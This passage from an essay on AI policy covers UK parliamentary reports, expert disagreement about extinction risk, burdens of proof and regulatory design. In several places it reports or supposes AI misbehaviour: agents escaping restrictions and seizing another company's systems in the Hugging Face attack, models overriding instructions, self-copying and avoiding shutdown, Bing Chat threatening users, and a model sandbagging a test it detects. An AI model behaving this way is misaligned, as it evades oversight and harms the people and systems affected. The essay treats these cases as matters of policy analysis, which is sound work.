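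The committee called for an AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems and models, and a single regulator to enforce them. It noted that existing laws apply mostly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with the user and not the designer. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or stop a release they consider too dangerous. The committee thought some uses should be illegal, such as subliminal manipulation and the inappropriate use of biometric data, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

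Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists the dangers that the committee examined, which range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that override instructions and spread harm beyond human control. The committee cited the July incident at OpenAI in connection with the last of these. It did not rank either kind of risk above the other. Sobel said that regulation should target "the areas of AI development and usage that pose the greatest risks".

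When he presented the report, Sobel said it was fundamentally about making sure people know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and can get redress if something goes wrong. A rejected job applicant needs both, but neither would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which Sobel had proposed banning in the same month. Different remedies make sense because an applicant can challenge a decision afterwards, but no redress would be possible after a permanent loss of human control.

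Sobel's example counts against the idea that legislators who worry about superintelligence lose interest in discrimination. But he is only one MP, whereas a whole committee wrote the report. Parliament would also have less time for each proposal if it took up both.

### "Guardrails for Growth"

In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which SCL summarises. The committee heard developers promise never to release an unsafe model, but found that companies used different safety thresholds and each judged for itself whether it had met them. Former employees described commercial pressure, as well as contracts and financial arrangements that discouraged staff from raising concerns.

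The committee found ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards. Most concern powerful models. For example, the UK lacks legal powers to inspect these models, control their training and testing, or halt a release. The ninth weakness on the list concerns redress for people harmed by AI.

It proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service. These powers would apply during development as well as after release, so they could cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The regulator would be separate from the AI Security Institute, which would provide technical evidence. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept.

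That division of labour would take the decision about acceptable risk away from the companies. Ministers would have to say how low a risk must be before a company may go ahead, a question that OpenAI's witness avoided in New York.

| Committee | How it weighed the risks | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee, August 2023 | "The Existential challenge" last in a list of twelve | A "tightly-focussed AI Bill" |
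| Lords communications committee, February 2024 | Existential concerns "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities" | Faster action on near-term risks; compulsory tests for the riskiest models |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Strictest rules for "the greatest risks", whether from a use or a model | An AI bill and a single regulator |
| Commons business and science committee, November 2026 | Ministers should decide which risks are acceptable | A safety bill and a regulator able to stop training |

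Part of the change between 2023 and 2026 comes from the committees' different jobs. A human rights committee will look for discrimination, and an inquiry into AI safety will hear more about dangerous models. The evidence had also changed, above all with the Hugging Face attack.

### Burnham's evidence and the Manchester compact

Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that the world must heed warnings of an existential risk from AI, as Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm, and read out parts of a letter from the AI Security Institute.

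Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes the letter's main conclusion, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The Institute's staff stressed that they were "highly uncertain", including about whether AI would ever build more capable AI without human involvement (*recursive self-improvement*). They gave no probability of extinction. Still, the government's own experts now took seriously an ability that the Commons science committee had told people in 2023 not to expect of AI.

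Burnham also talked about a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take some services offline the week before. He said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified who they were. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But the Lords committee had named attacks on public services as a realistic near-term danger, and the attack on the department supports the committee's decision to focus on such risks.

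His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact", an agreement that he wanted G20 leaders to sign at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles:

- People stay in control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
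- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals.

These principles would help with both kinds of risk, since hospitals and benefits offices also need people who can correct a faulty system. They do not include a ban on superintelligence. A compact would not bind companies by itself, because each country would have to make it law. The G20 works by consensus, and Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The UK can at least offer expertise, since its AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart (Associated Press, 2026).

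Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait until the 2027 summit to act. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked companies to be transparent and to work with the Institute. The Associated Press' account of his evidence mentions no promise of a UK law. In September officials had threatened developers with legislation if they were not open about new models, but this did not commit the government to legislate. More than two years after the election, Labour had not introduced the binding rules for frontier developers promised in its manifesto.

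## Where the disagreement lies

One person may oppose an AI law because they think a catastrophe very unlikely, while another may expect a catastrophe but doubt that the same law would prevent it. Most of the arguments that legislators have heard are about facts, the standard of proof, values, remedies, or the effects and motives of talking about extinction. New evidence could change minds about some of these but would do little to settle others.

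### What people expect to happen

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute studied why informed people disagree so much about the danger of AI. It recruited 22 people for the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which it summarises in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended some of them, and others came through the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

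Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
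| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

By the end, the worried group's estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well.

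The two groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Their estimates over 1,000 years, in the last row of the table, were much closer, but these also cover large falls in population or well-being, so they don't show that the sceptics expected extinction eventually.

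The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, such as Carlsmith's. One reader of the Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another agreed, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong and that this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. Their doubt is a reason to lower the estimate of the risk, though superforecasters earned their record on questions about the next few years.

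Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if such abilities were found, because they wanted demonstrations and not just theory, while the worried group would worry slightly less if they were not. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

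The Hugging Face attack in 2026 was roughly this kind of demonstration, because the agents escaped their restrictions and took control of another company's systems. It should make a sceptic somewhat more concerned, but it does not fully match the crux because OpenAI could still shut down the test runs. Ordinary progress would probably shift views less, since AI's near-term economic effects and many improvements in its capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group. Someone who expects institutions to adopt AI slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could test that view by watching how quickly hospitals and power companies let AI make decisions without approval.

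The study had only 22 participants, and the Institute selected them because they disagreed, so the results cannot show how opinion divides among experts in general. They are better evidence that discussion alone will not produce agreement. For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people's estimates depend partly on what their peers think. But legislators do not need the two groups to agree before acting. A forecast of 0.12 per cent is about one chance in 830, and many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high.

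### How much proof a law needs

In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and Arvind Narayanan, published an essay calling for evidence-based AI policy. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that this demand can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. They see the same attitude in Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

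Opponents of either kind of rule can argue against it by demanding evidence. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford technology centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. But New York employers with bad audit results had good reason not to publish them, so legislators can infer little about how common discrimination is from a lack of published evidence.

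Casper and colleagues think the evidence about AI is skewed in several ways. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, but its subtler associations are harder to detect. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect the warnings.

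The three also complain that five of the essay's seventeen authors did not disclose their ties to AI companies. The group listed such ties when it published a fuller version of its case in 2025. The complaint about disclosure was fair, but it does not show that the essay's argument was wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, the EU had adopted 14 at least in part by their count in February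 2025, and the UK only one, its AI Security Institute.

They consider the downside of process rules practically negligible, since the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. This is persuasive for a handful of frontier developers, but less so for rules on hiring software, which could apply to thousands of employers. New York's experience suggests that a law can create paperwork without much useful evidence.

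Bommasani and his co-authors are closer to this position than the titles of the two papers suggest. By July 2025 they were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, make large AI companies publish more about their safety practices and protect outsiders who test models in good faith. They also warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used uncertainty to delay regulation. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much proof a government needs before it adopts expensive measures that are hard to reverse, such as a ban or a long pause.

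Waiting for that proof risks damage in the meantime. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion a year, and a study would take a year to show whether a danger is real. If the danger is real, it would do $30 billion of damage in that year without the rule. At a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, waiting saves $1 billion but has an expected cost of $3 billion. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected cost is $600 million, so waiting is better.

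The calculation assumes that the study will settle the question and that money can make up for the damage. Waiting is much more harmful if the evidence can arrive only with the disaster, as with extinction, or if companies hold the data and nobody requires them to share it. It is less harmful when a test takes a few weeks and officials can correct mistakes afterwards. That is often true of a hiring tool, although the harm from the delay falls on rejected applicants.

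The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the two sides do not bear the same burden of proof. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments examine many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm. Price suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk that society should accept from AI. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is 12,000 times as high, though a flight and a century of AI development are hardly comparable.

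Price's principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it does not show that any particular remedy would work. A ban could also be a terrible mistake if it prevented the discovery of treatments for common diseases. People who want strong evidence before strict rules might change their minds after more incidents like the one at Hugging Face, or after a laboratory trial in which AI clearly helped novices. People who want to act early should be reassured if several years of mandatory reporting reveal no serious near misses.

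### Future people and people harmed now

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Musk. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The four objected three days later in a statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

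They objected partly to the letter's values. They described *longtermism*, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future, as a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the harm AI is doing today. They pointed to workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies have taken, and migrants who face automated border controls.

The weight a government gives to future people can change its decisions. Suppose it can fund either a programme that will certainly save 10,000 lives or research that would cut the chance of extinction by one in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, the research would save an expected 800 lives, so a government that counts only living people should fund the programme. If it also counts 200 billion people who might live later, the research would save an expected 20,800 lives and is the better choice.

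Someone who cares only about living people can still give priority to preventing extinction. Price bases his case mainly on the 8 billion people now alive. If the research cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 of them. So the disagreement may be about how large the risk is and whether anyone knows how to reduce it, even when it seems to be about future generations.

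Adding up lives also leaves out part of what the critics care about. A company that profits from an artist's work without permission owes that artist something, however many other people it might save. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a similar concern about poorer countries. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions treating them as the most important. It argues that wealthy countries' focus on extinction encourages investment at the expense of people elsewhere and overlooks their present suffering.

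Extinction would kill people in poor countries too, so an impartial concern for everyone's survival does not favour the rich. The critics have a stronger argument when they ask who decides which risks come first and who bears the burden. Researchers can study how often a government has to choose between protecting future lives and addressing injustice today, but no experiment can establish how much one matters compared with the other.

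### Rules on uses and rules on models

People's values do not reliably predict which remedies they prefer. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors reject talk of imaginary "powerful digital minds", yet they want companies to document and disclose their models' training data and design. Such a rule would apply to models however customers used them. DAIR also agreed with the open letter's proposal for systems to identify AI-generated media. The French, German and Italian governments, by contrast, preferred rules on uses.

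Rules on uses suit harms that depend on the setting, and rules on models suit dangerous abilities and faults that many products share. The practical dispute is often about the threshold at which rules should cover a model. To narrow it, Casper and colleagues distinguish between process rules and substantive rules. They think a rough threshold is good enough for a process rule, because a company included by mistake only has to submit some extra documents. A substantive rule needs a more careful analysis of costs and benefits. This difference may be why Newsom accepted in SB 53 the kind of threshold he had rejected in SB 1047, though he did not say so.

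Several measures could help with both kinds of risk, though they would not work in the same way for each.

| Measure | Use for a hiring tool | Use for a frontier model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows that several employers have found the same fault | Reveals escapes and near misses before a larger disaster | Companies may not notice or report incidents |
| Independent audits | Compare selection rates using real applicants | Test dangerous abilities and check safeguards | Auditors may check documents without testing the system |
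| Liability | Lets rejected applicants claim compensation | Makes developers pay for damage such as a cyberattack | Victims may not know the cause, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest measure to agree on. It costs little compared with a ban, and a regulator can use the reports without deciding which risk matters most. Legislators still have to define an incident. A definition that requires deaths would exclude both an unfair hiring tool and a model that escapes its restrictions without hurting anyone.

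Audits need more adaptation, because an auditor who can compare the selection rates of men and women may know nothing about testing a model's hacking ability. A single law could require both kinds of audit, but each would need its own standards and experts.

Liability can discourage companies from looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that a worried engineer's email could help an opposing lawyer in court. If a developer loses a case because it wrote down a danger, its rivals may write down less. Casper and colleagues would therefore require companies to document risks, and would let courts compare each company's documents with those of similar companies. Companies could then gain no advantage by never testing for problems such as bias in a hiring tool or deception in a frontier model.

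Evidence about how these laws work could change which approach people prefer. More incidents like the Hugging Face attack would weaken the case for regulating uses alone. If small, specialised models caused as much damage as large ones, supporters of computation thresholds would need another way to choose which models to cover.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters in 2023 that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). DAIR also warned that it was dangerous to become distracted by a fantasy of an AI utopia or apocalypse, and a *Nature* editorial that June agreed. On this view, the time legislators spend on extinction leaves them less time for discrimination, fake images or the treatment of workers.

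Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people (3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third). They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

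Reading about existential risks made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause such a disaster. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants were more concerned about immediate harms, which they considered more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. That is odd if they had human extinction in mind, and it suggests the scale did not measure differences in severity very well.

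Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had found no consistent sign of distraction, which is a fair reading of their mixed results. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

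A blogger went further in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments cannot support that, because participants read a few headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards. They could rate both kinds of risk highly, but a legislator who spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend it on hiring software. The experiments also did not examine how governments and foundations divide their research money. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks was not "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

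Legislators' actions are more relevant, but the evidence from them is mixed. The House of Lords committee's complaint about the British government's focus on high-stakes AI safety supports the charge. But California's legislature passed SB 53 and the first bill on dismissals by AI in the same month, and the EU gave mostly practical reasons for postponing its duties for hiring tools. To test the charge properly, researchers could compare committee time, staff and grants for each kind of risk before and after 2023. They would also need to estimate what officials would have done without warnings about extinction.

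Warnings of extinction may not be a good way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages with 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They think people avoid the subject of death, struggle to imagine exponential growth and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. If they are right, someone who wants strict rules for frontier models has a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

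### Who benefits from the warnings?

Critics also suspect that warnings about extinction help the companies that issue them. Price quotes the *Nature* editorial's argument that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". DAIR argues that exaggerating what AI can do makes the machine seem responsible for its actions, when the people who built it are responsible. Mitchell said the 2023 letter's account of AI benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, and Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was one of the institute's major donors.

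The claim about investment is plausible, because a company that says its product could overpower humanity is also saying the product is extremely capable. The claim about regulation is easier to check, because executives who warn of extinction in order to avoid regulation should oppose laws based on those warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic took different sides on one such law, SB 1047. Many people who warn about extinction, such as Stuart Russell, are academics who do not run frontier companies.

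Industry can also benefit from playing down the danger. Casper and colleagues compare today's demands for more proof with those of tobacco companies in the 1960s. European AI companies pressed for lighter rules on foundation models while their governments insisted that the risks lay in applications. A company may also emphasise the risk of extinction when speaking to investors and the uncertainty when speaking to regulators. Legislators therefore cannot use commercial motives to determine which side is right.

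Price advises decision-makers to ignore attacks on people's motives unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Motives matter a great deal when only the company can see the evidence, as when OpenAI judged its own model's safeguards, but much less for a published argument such as Carlsmith's, which readers can check. Internal emails and lobbying records would be the best evidence for the charge, particularly if they showed executives planning to use talk of extinction to defeat other rules. Without such evidence, critics can show that the warnings are sometimes convenient for companies, but not that this is why executives make them.

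### Separate groups of researchers

The division also appears in which researchers work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 relevant papers from more than 100,000 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed work on subjects such as loss of control as *safety*, and work on subjects such as fairness and accountability as *ethics*.

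Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

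The separation is real, but some of their conclusions go too far. They stress that a few people hold the two fields together, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4 per cent, so most of that concentration would exist in any network of this shape. They also classify 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed, but an author could qualify just by using keywords from both lists, so this does not prove that half of them work seriously on both subjects.

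Ethics researchers and safety researchers can publish separately without disagreeing, as heart surgeons and cancer specialists usually do. Separation becomes a problem when both groups need the same knowledge. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers want to explain automated decisions to the people affected, while safety researchers develop tools for seeing how a model works inside. Those tools might help an auditor find out why a hiring program rejects women.

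The nearly equal numbers of safety and ethics papers are weak evidence against the distraction charge, at least for research at these conferences. But the totals cannot show how many more ethics papers researchers would have written if interest in extinction had been lower, and they exclude industry reports and most work outside computer science.

### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

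In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argue that the two groups can cooperate without settling their differences. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same practical measure without having to agree on the deeper reasons for it. Such an agreement is useful when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different beliefs adopted.

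Stix and Maas also compare how earlier groups of experts fared. In the 1970s, biologists worried about a new method of combining DNA met at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards. Scientists who opposed missile defences kept to a few agreed aims, and helped prepare the way for a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled bitterly in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the researchers lost political influence as a result. These cases make it plausible that legislators find it easier to ignore experts who are attacking one another. Three cases cannot prove that experts have more influence when they are united, however, especially as the missile treaty also depended on what the two governments wanted.

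Incident reporting fits the proposal well. A civil rights campaigner might support it to expose discrimination, and a researcher worried about superintelligence might support it to learn about AI systems escaping human control. Most of the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues recommend would also appeal to both, because they do not depend on a particular view of the danger. A legislator can also support SB 53 without believing that AI threatens human extinction.

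Such agreements are less useful when people's reasons for supporting a policy determine its details. The campaigner and the researcher may both support incident reporting and then disagree about whether the regulator should hire statisticians or computer security experts. The approach also cannot produce much support for a ban on superintelligence, because few people would want one unless they thought superintelligence was dangerous. Stix and Maas argue that people often exaggerate the trade-offs between the two agendas, but a regulator with a small staff will still have to choose what to investigate first.

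Legislators could go a little further by agreeing in advance how they would respond to particular evidence. Bommasani and his co-authors recommend such *if-then* commitments, which governments already use in areas such as disaster policy. A law might say, for example, that if an independent tester finds that a model can copy itself to outside computers and avoid shutdown, its developer must stop training more capable models until a regulator has approved new safeguards. A sceptic gives up little by accepting this rule, because they expect it never to apply. A worried legislator gets a stronger response than they could pass today. The two would still have to agree on who runs the test, and the rule would fail if a model detected the test and performed below its ability.
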